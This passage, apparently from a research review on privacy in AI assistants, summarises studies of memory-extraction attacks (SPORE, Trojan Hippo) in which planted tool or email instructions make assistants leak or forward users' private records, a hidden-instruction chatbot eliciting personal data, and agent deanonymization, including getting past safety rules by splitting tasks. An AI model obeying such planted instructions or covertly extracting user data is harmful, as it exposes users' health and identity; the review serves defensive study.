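Separate memories keep out other users, but an assistant also passes information to other programs. If Ruth asks it to book a doctor's appointment, it may send her thyroid condition to the booking service along with the date, much as Gemini put remembered facts into emails. Gao and colleagues developed an attack, SPORE, in which a malicious tool draws out such details deliberately. (Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Spore*, gave the same name to a different attack, which uses as little as one query to narrow a private detail in an agent's memory to a few candidates.)

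SPORE assumes that the attacker runs a tool that the victim's assistant already uses, such as a weather or search service from a marketplace for third-party tools. The attacker can change what the tool returns at any time, and can open an ordinary account with the same assistant to practise the attack. They cannot see the assistant's instructions, model or memory. The attack also requires the assistant to retrieve memories automatically by comparing them with the latest text it received, including text from a tool.

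Under that design, the tool's reply serves as the search query for the user's memory, so the tool can influence which records come up. In SPORE, the tool's first reply contains an instruction that stays in the assistant's record of the current session and gets the assistant to pass retrieved records back to the tool. The next replies contain only text on a subject the attacker picks to bring up records not yet seen. Earlier attacks combined instruction and subject in a single message, and because the instruction was always the same, they kept retrieving the same records. Just before the assistant reaches its limit on tool calls, a last reply can leave behind an instruction that restarts the process later.

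Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on two memories of 200 records, one drawn from real exchanges between patients and doctors and the other from long everyday dialogues. The table gives the share of records extracted with GPT-5-mini as the model and three records retrieved at a time.

| User requests that call the tool | Medical memory | Everyday memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ("unlimited" triggers) | 80.0% | 57.5% |
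| 20, each followed by other questions in the same session | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 1, followed by other questions in the same session | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 1, with the restart instruction saved in long-term memory and 200 later questions | 76.5% | 69.0% |

A search tool used every day could receive 200 requests within months, but one used occasionally would receive far fewer. The attack in the last row is more troubling because it needed only a single call. However, the later questions in that test were on the everyday subject that the attacker had tied to the saved instruction, and the share fell to 42.0% with questions on less similar subjects. As with MEXTRA, retrieving more records at once increased the risk. In the 200-request test on medical records, the share rose from about 60% with two records to 90.5% with six.

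The victim might notice something wrong, because the assistant answered the user's question properly only 61.5% of the time in the 200-request test. SPORE's extraction rates were lower in most tests on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, where the researchers set up their own agents with Mem0 and the medical test data. It extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records there across the three patterns of use.

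Gao and colleagues tested two defences, both in the 200-request setting with the medical memory. Adding instructions that forbid the assistant to transmit private data lowered SPORE's extraction rate from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having a separate model screen each tool reply for planted instructions lowered it to 54.0%. The same defences cut the rate of RAG-Thief, the strongest of the older attacks, from 30.0% to 1.5% and 10.0% respectively. The researchers argue that SPORE held up better because an automated search had already refined its instructions to get past safety rules written in ordinary language.

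They recommend letting each tool access only the kinds of record it needs and enforcing that rule outside the model, but they did not test this. The rule would stop a weather service from seeing Ruth's medication. It would protect her less against a malicious pharmacy service, which could plausibly claim to need her health records.

A rule of this kind failed to protect Claude's users in 2026. To stop web pages from extracting private data, Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

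### What stricter rules cost

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawbacks of access rules most clearly. It studies a related attack that needs no malicious tool and assumes the attacker can only send the user an email. When the assistant reads the inbox, it stores an instruction from that email in its memory. When the user later brings up tax, health or another sensitive subject, the assistant forwards the user's message to the attacker. Redacting the stored history would not protect that message, because it is new.

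The researchers built a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory and let 100 ordinary sessions pass between the email and the sensitive question. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. They also tested four defences and measured how many ordinary tasks the assistant could still do. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable store of past conversations.

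| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | none |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | recall of the assistant's earlier replies |
| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 5% | 71% | facts learned from email |
| Store text in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | small losses across tasks |
| Block sending once a session has touched email, or memories derived from it | 0% | 71% | reading an email and then replying to it |

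The task figures give equal weight to seven kinds of task, so a defence can disable one kind completely and still score well. Blocking all sending leaves the average at 71%, but few people would want an email assistant that can't answer an email it has read. Someone who only uses it to search old messages would lose almost nothing.

Some of these rules should also hinder SPORE, although nobody has tested them against it. Storing only the user's messages would keep the restart instruction out of long-term memory, preventing the result in the last row of the SPORE table, but it would not stop extraction within a session. Blocking outgoing calls after any reply from an untrusted tool would stop that too, but would also prevent the assistant from using several outside tools in a row.

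Another option is to compare each reply with the stored records and block any match, which would catch verbatim copies. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs from their experiments and found that 100 revealed sensitive information. In 12 of those, exact matching would have found no stored item, because the model had paraphrased or shortened it. A filter on replies would also miss SPORE, because the records leave in a tool call that the user never sees. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a reply can also hint at a stored fact without mentioning it.

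### If the stored records say less

Redacting or condensing the records before storage would not prevent any of these attacks. An attacker would probably extract about as many records, but each would reveal less.

None of these studies tested redaction. The closest evidence comes from SCMemory, one of three memory designs in the SPORE experiments, which condenses long exchanges and retrieves records only when it classes them as necessary. In the 200-request test, SPORE extracted 55.0% of the medical records from SCMemory, against 80.0% from the plain store. The extracted text had a similarity of 0.82 to the stored records, against 1.00 for the plain store. For the everyday memory, the share extracted was 26.5%, against 57.5% from the plain store. Gao and colleagues think the stricter retrieval explains the lower rates, so the rates are weak evidence about the effect of summarising. The condensed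 memory also did not always yield vaguer text. When a single call planted the restart instruction, SPORE extracted 69.5% of the medical records with a similarity of 0.99. A similarity score can't show whether the drug name or the address survived. A more direct test is to plant a unique string in a history and look for it in the summary.

How much the redacted records reveal depends on who receives them. A colleague who recognised Ruth's rota would also learn about her tablets, while a stranger would learn much less about her than from the originals.

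Removing a user's name from stored records does not protect her from a tool that can already identify her. Some tools require the assistant to prove which user it is acting for, through the OAuth 2.1 login standard. Gao and colleagues point out that a malicious tool could read the user's identity from that proof and attach it to every record it extracts.

Condensing can also make extraction quicker. MEXTRA needed 30 requests to get a quarter of EHRAgent's memory. But some assistants put their whole list of saved facts into every input, so a single successful request could extract the entire profile. That profile would contain fewer details about Ruth than her full history. Piet and colleagues include this design among their four and compare it to ChatGPT's saved memories.

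Redaction makes the most sense where a shared memory only supplies worked examples. Masking the patient's number in a query about blood results probably makes the query no worse as an example for EHRAgent. But a personal memory has to supply the details that redaction removes. If Ruth asked her assistant to write to her landlord again, a redacted history would leave it without his name or her address.

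## Inferring personal attributes the user never stated

Someone with a copy of Ruth's redacted history can use a language model to make a fair guess at her age, income and country of residence from the remaining text, even though it states none of them. They don't need to trick her assistant to do this. Access controls can't prevent these guesses when the reader is entitled to the text.

### How a model makes the guess

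During training, a model learns which topics, words and habits are typical of which kinds of people. Ruth's redacted rota question still mentions a renal ward and a son at school, so its author is probably a nurse aged between the late twenties and late forties. Nurses' pay in Britain mostly follows published scales, which gives a rough income. She writes "mould", so she is unlikely to be American. Thyroid conditions are more common in women, so her thyroid tablets make it more likely that the author is a woman.

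The mix of languages can also reveal personal attributes, since someone who writes in English but asks for help with family messages in Urdu probably has ties to Pakistan or India. If the log includes message times, questions sent at four in the morning from Monday to Wednesday suggest night shifts, even if the user never mentions work. The experiments below measure what can be inferred from people's words, not how much timing adds.

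Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, were the first to show that off-the-shelf language models can infer many personal attributes that people never stated. In one example, a person complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. Earlier software for profiling authors needed labelled training data and mostly covered age and gender. Staab and colleagues instead put a person's comments into a fixed prompt and asked for three ranked guesses at each of eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status.

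The researchers tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles. They labelled the users' personal attributes by hand, which took about 112 hours, and kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%). The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using a human reader.

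Careful readers inferred the labels from what the Reddit users wrote, and nobody checked them with the users. The labels also cover only attributes that the readers could work out. The 85.5% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful reader about attributes that can be inferred from the text. GPT-4 would be right less often if it had to guess every attribute of a randomly chosen user.

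Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to remove places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes the tool supported, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% when the original text gave the answer almost directly, but only from 78% to 64% when a reader had to work it out.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. In a simulation, the researchers gave one GPT-4 chatbot a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

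Later research moved on to personality, with mixed results. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) examines chatbots that draw out a user's traits in open conversation. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used real histories in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, they collected over 62,000 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the US and the UK, and their model reached up to 60% accuracy on traits such as agreeableness. That figure means little without the accuracy of a simple guess for comparison. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models infer personality from 555 interviews, compared the results with the speakers' own questionnaire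 scores, and concluded that the models' ability was limited.

### Complete ChatGPT histories from four countries

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the largest test on real assistant histories with self-reported answers, in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. In February 2026, people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT exports and filled in a survey about themselves. The analysis covers 1,057 of them.

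The researchers first measured how much people disclose openly. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Work and education accounted for a quarter of these, followed by lifestyle and state of mind. Only 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender. The median user first disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. Disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate, so deleting only the oldest chats would leave much of the personal information in place.

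Next, the researchers removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the rest to the same model and asked for the user's country, gender and age bracket (18–24, 25–34, 35–44 or 45 and over). They scored the answers by weighted F1, which starts from two measures for each group. For women, precision is the share of the model's "female" guesses that were right (0.76), and recall is the share of all women that it identified (0.50). F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high:

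F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size. With 360 women at an F1 of 0.61 and 697 men at 0.84, it comes to:

(360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 = 0.76

The table compares the model with two baselines. The first always picks the most common group. The second is XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on word frequencies, writing style, topics and sentiment in these users' messages.

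| Attribute | Always the most common group | XGBoost, full history | Llama, first 5% of history | Llama, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The average history had over a thousand messages, so 5% is still several dozen, far more than Ruth's three messages. For age, the model with the full history barely beat XGBoost.

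Weighted F1 also makes the gender result look stronger than it is. Guessing "male" for everyone would be right for 66% of these users but would score only 0.52, because it gets every woman wrong. Llama was right for 76%, a gain of ten percentage points. The gain was much larger for country, where always guessing India would be right for 43% of users and Llama was right for 81%.

The country score of 0.86 may partly reflect place names that ordinary redaction would delete. The filter looked for statements about the user, so a question about buses from Lagos to Abuja could pass. Zaman and Garimella's introduction describes a further step that uses software to remove named places, but according to their methods section, they used that software only to audit disclosures, and only on English messages. The donors were also younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries'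 populations, which may have made some of them easier to classify.

### Compared with search and YouTube histories

Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google and YouTube histories. Zaman and Garimella ran the same kind of test on each source, but for four other attributes instead of country. These are the weighted F1 scores.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google Search | YouTube videos watched |
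|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories predicted age, education and voting best, perhaps because people explain their circumstances when they ask for help. Searches predicted religion best, since people look up prayers and rituals directly. Even so, income and voting were hard to predict from every source.

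The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 people were men and guessing "male" every time would score 0.74. With only 38 women, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between sources are probably noise. Still, an assistant's provider can apparently learn about as much from a user's chats as a search company can from that user's searches.

### When the guess is a stereotype

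Zaman and Garimella asked the model to explain each guess briefly, and read 600 of the explanations. Four assumptions kept coming up:

- People who ask about technical subjects are men.
- People with advanced technical skills live in the West.
- People who write fluent English are American.
- People with up-to-date interests are young.

A model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer, but the errors fit these assumptions. The model took 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It didn't identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It put 89 of the 190 Pakistanis and 51 of the 206 Nigerians in the wrong country. According to the paper's discussion, the model took all 140 of them for Americans or Britons. That can't be right, because it named those two countries only 113 times in the whole study, though they did make up 91% of its guesses outside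 the four countries.

An assistant can make the same mistake while it is talking to the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open-weight models on 14,000 conversations generated from templates. The simulated users asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits that earlier research had linked to particular groups. To find out what each model inferred about the user, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state and asked the model questions whose answers depended on the user's background. All three models inferred personal attributes from the stereotyped topics, especially gender and race. In some cases the inference persisted even when the user had stated the opposite at the start. For example, a man who discussed clothing design could be classed as a woman.

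A correct guess about a user's personal attributes reveals something they may have wanted to keep private, while a wrong one can lead an assistant to give a woman in Lahore advice about American taxes, or an advertiser to leave her out of a job campaign. She may never find out why, and so be unable to correct the guess.

Redaction may make wrong guesses more likely. If it removes an engineer's statement that she is a woman, the model has only her Linux questions to infer her gender from, and may guess that she is a man.

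Some guesses are more reliable than others. When Llama guessed Pakistan, it was right 98% of the time, but it missed nearly half of the Pakistanis. An observer could therefore be nearly certain about the Pakistanis Llama identified, but Llama mislabelled most of those it missed.

### Why a diagnosis is a harder target

The study covered only four countries and two genders, each with many users. A diagnosis may apply to one user in fifty, and at that rate even a good guesser produces mostly false alarms. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20 of 1,000 users have a thyroid condition, and that a model correctly flags 16 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. That makes 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the 65 people it flags have the condition. An F1 of 0.76 on gender doesn't measure how well a model would infer a rare diagnosis.

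The inference depends on whether the text contains a specific clue. Ruth's redacted history still contains one, the name of her tablets. If she had mentioned only tiredness, the model would have had far less evidence.

The nearest evidence on health comes from *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 played people based on 240 profiles from a US health survey, each in a mental health chat with GPT-5.4. A separate call to GPT-5.4 then tried to infer 21 attributes from each transcript. It found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess at those was right 76.5% of the time. Across all 21 attributes, it recovered about a third of each profile. Its first guess about past or current mental health conditions was right in 222 of the 240 conversations.

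These results don't carry over easily to Ruth. The conversations were about mental health, so the subject was a strong clue. The simulated patients were also more forthcoming than real ones, as 97.5% of their chats contained evidence of a mental health condition, compared with 57.5% of real counselling transcripts. The scores don't separate facts the patient stated from facts the model had to deduce. Physical health conditions came up in only one conversation and medication in twelve, too few to show whether a model can recover a physical diagnosis.

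*A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested sanitised medical records and chatbot dialogues, and reports that an attacker can deduce a history of substance use. But the attacker in those tests already knows something about the person, such as how they speak, and uses it to find their record, so the method is closer to re-identification than to guessing from the text alone.

### Whether users see it coming

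Users can hold back revealing details only if they know which ones matter, and *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they often don't. In the study, 240 US adults each read four short synthetic comments. Every comment revealed one of eight personal attributes, and participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight. They rated the revealed attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. One comment revealed that its author was a taxi driver by mentioning driving people around. Participants also expected the model to infer many attributes that it couldn't, so being more cautious in general wouldn't help them choose which details to leave out.

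When the researchers showed participants what could be inferred from each comment, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four of their assigned comments, and 28% weren't concerned about any. The comments described invented people, so participants had little at stake. When participants reworded the comments to prevent the inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model had inferred from their own histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They picked half themselves, and the software picked the other half from those it classed as most sensitive. Participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences accurate. They were mostly curious and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

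Inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of only 1.7. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. One participant objected that the software had treated a job advert they had pasted in as a description of themselves.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 on average for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on their behalf. They were most protective of inferences about their relationships. The group was small, young and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' own software, so ChatGPT may infer different things. But the ratings suggest that many people who accept a personalised assistant would still object if it shared its inferences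 about them.

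## Linking a history to a named person

An observer who reads Ruth's redacted history can infer that she is a woman and a nurse, and roughly how old she is. Thousands of people share each detail, but few share all three. If only one resident of Tarnley fits all three, an observer with a list of residents can link the history to her name.

### How a few details shrink a crowd

Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of Tarnley's 50,000 residents are women, one in 75 is Ruth's age, one in 100 is a nurse and one in 50 has her thyroid condition. Each detail reduces the number of residents who could be Ruth.

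| Detail added | Share of residents | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 50,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 25,000 |
| Ruth's exact age | 1 in 75 | 333 |
| Nurse | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |
| Thyroid condition | 1 in 50 | 0.07 |

The last figure, 0.07, is the number of residents expected to match all four details by chance. Ruth matches them, so 0.07 is also roughly the chance that somebody else in town does. An observer who finds a woman who fits has almost certainly found Ruth.

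Multiplying the shares like this is valid only if the details are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another, but these details are related. If nine in ten nurses are women, the 333 women of Ruth's age include about six nurses instead of 3.3. And if the condition affects one woman in 30, the final figure is 0.2, three times as high but still well below one.

Vague details make a bigger difference. A redacted history rarely gives an exact age, and an observer who knows only that Ruth is in her thirties has about ten times as many women to consider. The original calculation then gives 0.67, and the chance that another woman in Tarnley matches Ruth's details rises to about a half.

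The observer must also be able to check each detail. Anyone can find out whether a neighbour is a nurse, but few people know who takes thyroid tablets. Without that detail, the observer is left with about three candidates.

### Voter lists, search logs and film ratings

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 US census that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The figure fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with 2000 census data and got 63% for ZIP code, sex and date of birth.

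Sweeney needed a second source to name people, so she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, sex and date of birth of 54,805 people. Hospital data then in circulation often listed ZIP code, sex and date of birth next to diagnoses, without names. According to the digital rights group EFF, she used the state's voter records to identify the governor, William Weld.

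A person can be unique in the data and still go unnamed. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test of volunteers in a DNA project who had put their data online. Of the 579 who gave all three details, Sweeney's team named 241, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of those names. Golle's figure suggests that more than 42% of them were unique, so the public records Sweeney's team used were probably incomplete.

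Free text can identify people in the same way. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries after replacing each user's name with a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, followed one user's searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people called Arnold. The searches led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). She often looked up her friends' illnesses, so her searches would have been misleading as a record of her own health.

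The third well-known case concerned film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb, where some of the same people had rated the same films. Their method compared titles, scores and dates, giving more weight to rarely rated films. It required the same kind of structured record in both sources and matching software written for that one task.

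AI agents remove much of the work of linking a history to a person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents plain instructions to find one Netflix user among 1,000 from a few of that user's ratings. The researchers had changed some scores by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method. With eight ratings, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and the older method were all right at least 97% of the time.

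Ko and colleagues also returned to the AOL logs. They picked 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, after removing those in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities for these histories, and the researchers could confirm 10 of them. The 40 came from about 1.6 million histories and seemed more likely than most to be identifiable, so the one-in-four rate can't be generalised to all AOL users.

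### Naming people from what they write

The most detailed evidence on text comes from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They first tested whether an agent could find the person behind an online profile by searching the web. So that they could check the agent's answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the user's name, username, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to them, but kept employers, universities, interests and colleagues' names.

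The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision was therefore 90% (226 of the 251 names it gave). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying a thousand people would cost $1,000 to $4,000. The European regulators' test of anonymity depends partly on whether identification takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, and these costs are hard to call disproportionate.

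The agent found fewer people in two small Reddit groups. It named 13 of 25 academics, with 5 wrong guesses, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed software careers, with 1 wrong guess. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only general talk about software.

Those users had all revealed their identities somewhere, but the people interviewed by Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that conducts interviews, had not. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts with some identifying details removed, including 125 interviews in which scientists described how they used AI in their research. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the 24 scientists who discussed published work, then had an agent search the web for publications matching each description. The agent rated its confidence in each candidate and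 explained what did and didn't fit.

Seven transcripts produced a match with "very high" confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the publications with the transcripts by hand. Some of the six matched publications were theses, which have a single author and therefore identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. Each attempt cost under $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got past the models' safety rules by splitting the work into steps that each looked harmless.

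Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists. By their own judgement, it identified nine correctly and gave two names that the transcripts contradicted. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names to confirm either count. The share identified is much smaller among people who weren't chosen for discussing their research. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested all 1,250 transcripts and could verify 43 matches (3.4%).

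Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been free to leave out identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interview script for the general workforce, a different group from the scientists, had assured people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

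### The four stages

It is hard to tell how the attack works from an agent that searches the web, because the search engine's contribution is unknown. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second version whose parts they could test separately. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, as would someone who knows a person's name and wants to find what they have written under another name.

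1. Extract: a model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of its author, covering matters such as jobs, places and interests. It does the same for the LinkedIn pages.
2. Search: a smaller model turns each profile into a vector, as in the memory systems that retrieve by meaning. The software then picks the 100 accounts whose vectors lie closest to the target's.
3. Reason: a cheap model reads the 100 profiles and chooses the likeliest or none. A stronger model then checks that one choice against the target.
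4. Calibrate: the stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker keeps only the answers above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer names and fewer mistakes.

In Ruth's case, the first stage would summarise her three exchanges as describing a renal nurse who works night shifts and has a son at primary school. The second would find people whose public pages contain similar details. The method relies on what people write about, although writing style can also link texts.

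Lermen and colleagues compared the method with a version of the Netflix attack adapted to use 332 professional attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table gives each attack's recall on the 987 people at two levels of precision.

| Attack | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
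| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the reasoning stage raised recall about tenfold. Comparing vectors finds plausible candidates but is poor at picking the right one, since two engineers at the same company have similar profiles. A model that reads both profiles can notice that a candidate studied in a different country from the person being matched. The 45.1% recall is only approximate, however, as the paper elsewhere gives 33.0% for the full pool of 89,000 accounts at the same precision.

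Increasing the number of accounts reduced the attack's success less than might be expected. At 90% precision, the full attack found 68.3% of its targets among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested that.

The amount a person had written made more difference. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of each of 9,781 film fans on Reddit into two artificial accounts, one for the main film forum and one for smaller ones, and tried to match the accounts by the films discussed. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of people whose two accounts shared one film and 48.1% of those whose accounts shared ten or more. An assistant's memory also accumulates details about its user, so a history that is safe to release after a month may not be safe after three years.

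The researchers also split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between. With 5,000 targets and 10,000 candidates, the full attack matched 67.3% of targets at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%, while the older method matched less than 0.5%. Many users could still be matched because their jobs, towns and hobbies had changed little over the year.

These experiments used models from 2025. Stronger ones have come out since, so the same method would probably find more people now.

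### When most targets have no match

In the tests above, every target had a counterpart among the candidates, but elsewhere many targets won't. A nurse may have no LinkedIn page or other public account, and then any name the attacker gives is wrong.

The effect on precision can be large. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the four-stage attack named the wrong person for about 0.46% of its targets. If that rate were the same for targets with and without a match, the results for 10,000 targets would be as follows.

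| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| One in ten | 451 | 46 | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 45 | 46 | 50% |

An attack that is almost always right in the first row is right no more than half the time in the last row, for the same reason that even a good test for a rare disease produces mostly false positives.

Lermen and colleagues use a formula that allows for two kinds of mistake:

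precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets that have a match and TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of matchable targets for which the attacker picks the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable targets for which the attacker picks someone. The table sets both error rates to 0.46%. That probably makes the attack look more accurate than it is, because a model that can't find the right person may pick the next most similar one, which would raise FPIR.

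The paper's own analysis is more favourable to the attacker. It uses the split Reddit accounts, with 5,000 targets that have a match and 5,000 that don't, and leaves out the last stage. In the table, precision falls as matches become rarer because the attacker keeps the same confidence threshold. In the paper's analysis, the attacker raises the threshold to keep precision at 90%, which lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues report that recall never fell below about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

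The test was too small to support that last figure. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the attack would correctly name nine of them. A precision of 90% then allows about one wrong name among the other 999,900 people. The researchers had only 5,000 targets without a match, and a single wrong name among those would have pushed the estimate far below 90%, so the attack must have made no errors there at that threshold. But no errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about six in 10,000, which would mean about 600 wrong names for every nine right ones. The result shows that a selective attacker can find some people when matches are uncommon, but not how reliable the names would be when matches are extremely rare.

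The chance that a history's author is among the candidates depends on who is searching. If a manager at Tarnley General knows that a history comes from one of the hospital's nurses, the staff list certainly contains its author. If a stranger has a thousand histories from anywhere in the world and searches LinkedIn, each author is much less likely to be listed. A wrong match also does harm, because it attaches one person's medical questions to somebody else.

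### From forum posts to chat histories

Hacker News users who link their LinkedIn pages mostly work in technology, have public careers and were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that, even after editing, these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the study's recall figures may be too high for other people. They argue that the rate of wrong names should be similar for other people, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more often about them. That is plausible for people who have written a lot, but nobody has checked whether the models' confidence is as reliable for profiles with less text. Splitting one person's Reddit account in two avoids the selection problem, but the two halves resemble each other more than a chat history resembles a LinkedIn page.

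People may be easier to identify from their history with an assistant than from forum posts. They expect the conversation to be private, and Ruth would be unlikely to post her address and her landlord's name on a forum. The ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected contained a lot of personal information. The assistant also asks questions. Ko and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions a painful knee and, when the assistant asks how it happened, adds when, where and during what activity. Li found that some projects in the Interviewer transcripts became identifiable only through the AI's follow-up questions.

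Chats are also harder to link to a person in some ways, because they are short and much of their text is about the task. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 45 words from the user per conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, compared with 335 words in a well-known set of blog posts (*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*). Users also ask on behalf of friends and paste in other people's writing, which can mislead an attacker just as Thelma Arnold's searches could have.

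Direct tests on chat histories are few and small. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group, had a model pick out 30 conversations with private content and masked the names, email addresses and file paths. An agent with web access correctly named one member of the group by combining the person's affiliation, research topic and rough location with publications and dated events in the chats. That person was probably a researcher, and researchers' work leaves unusually good public records. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the author down to a broad category of people.

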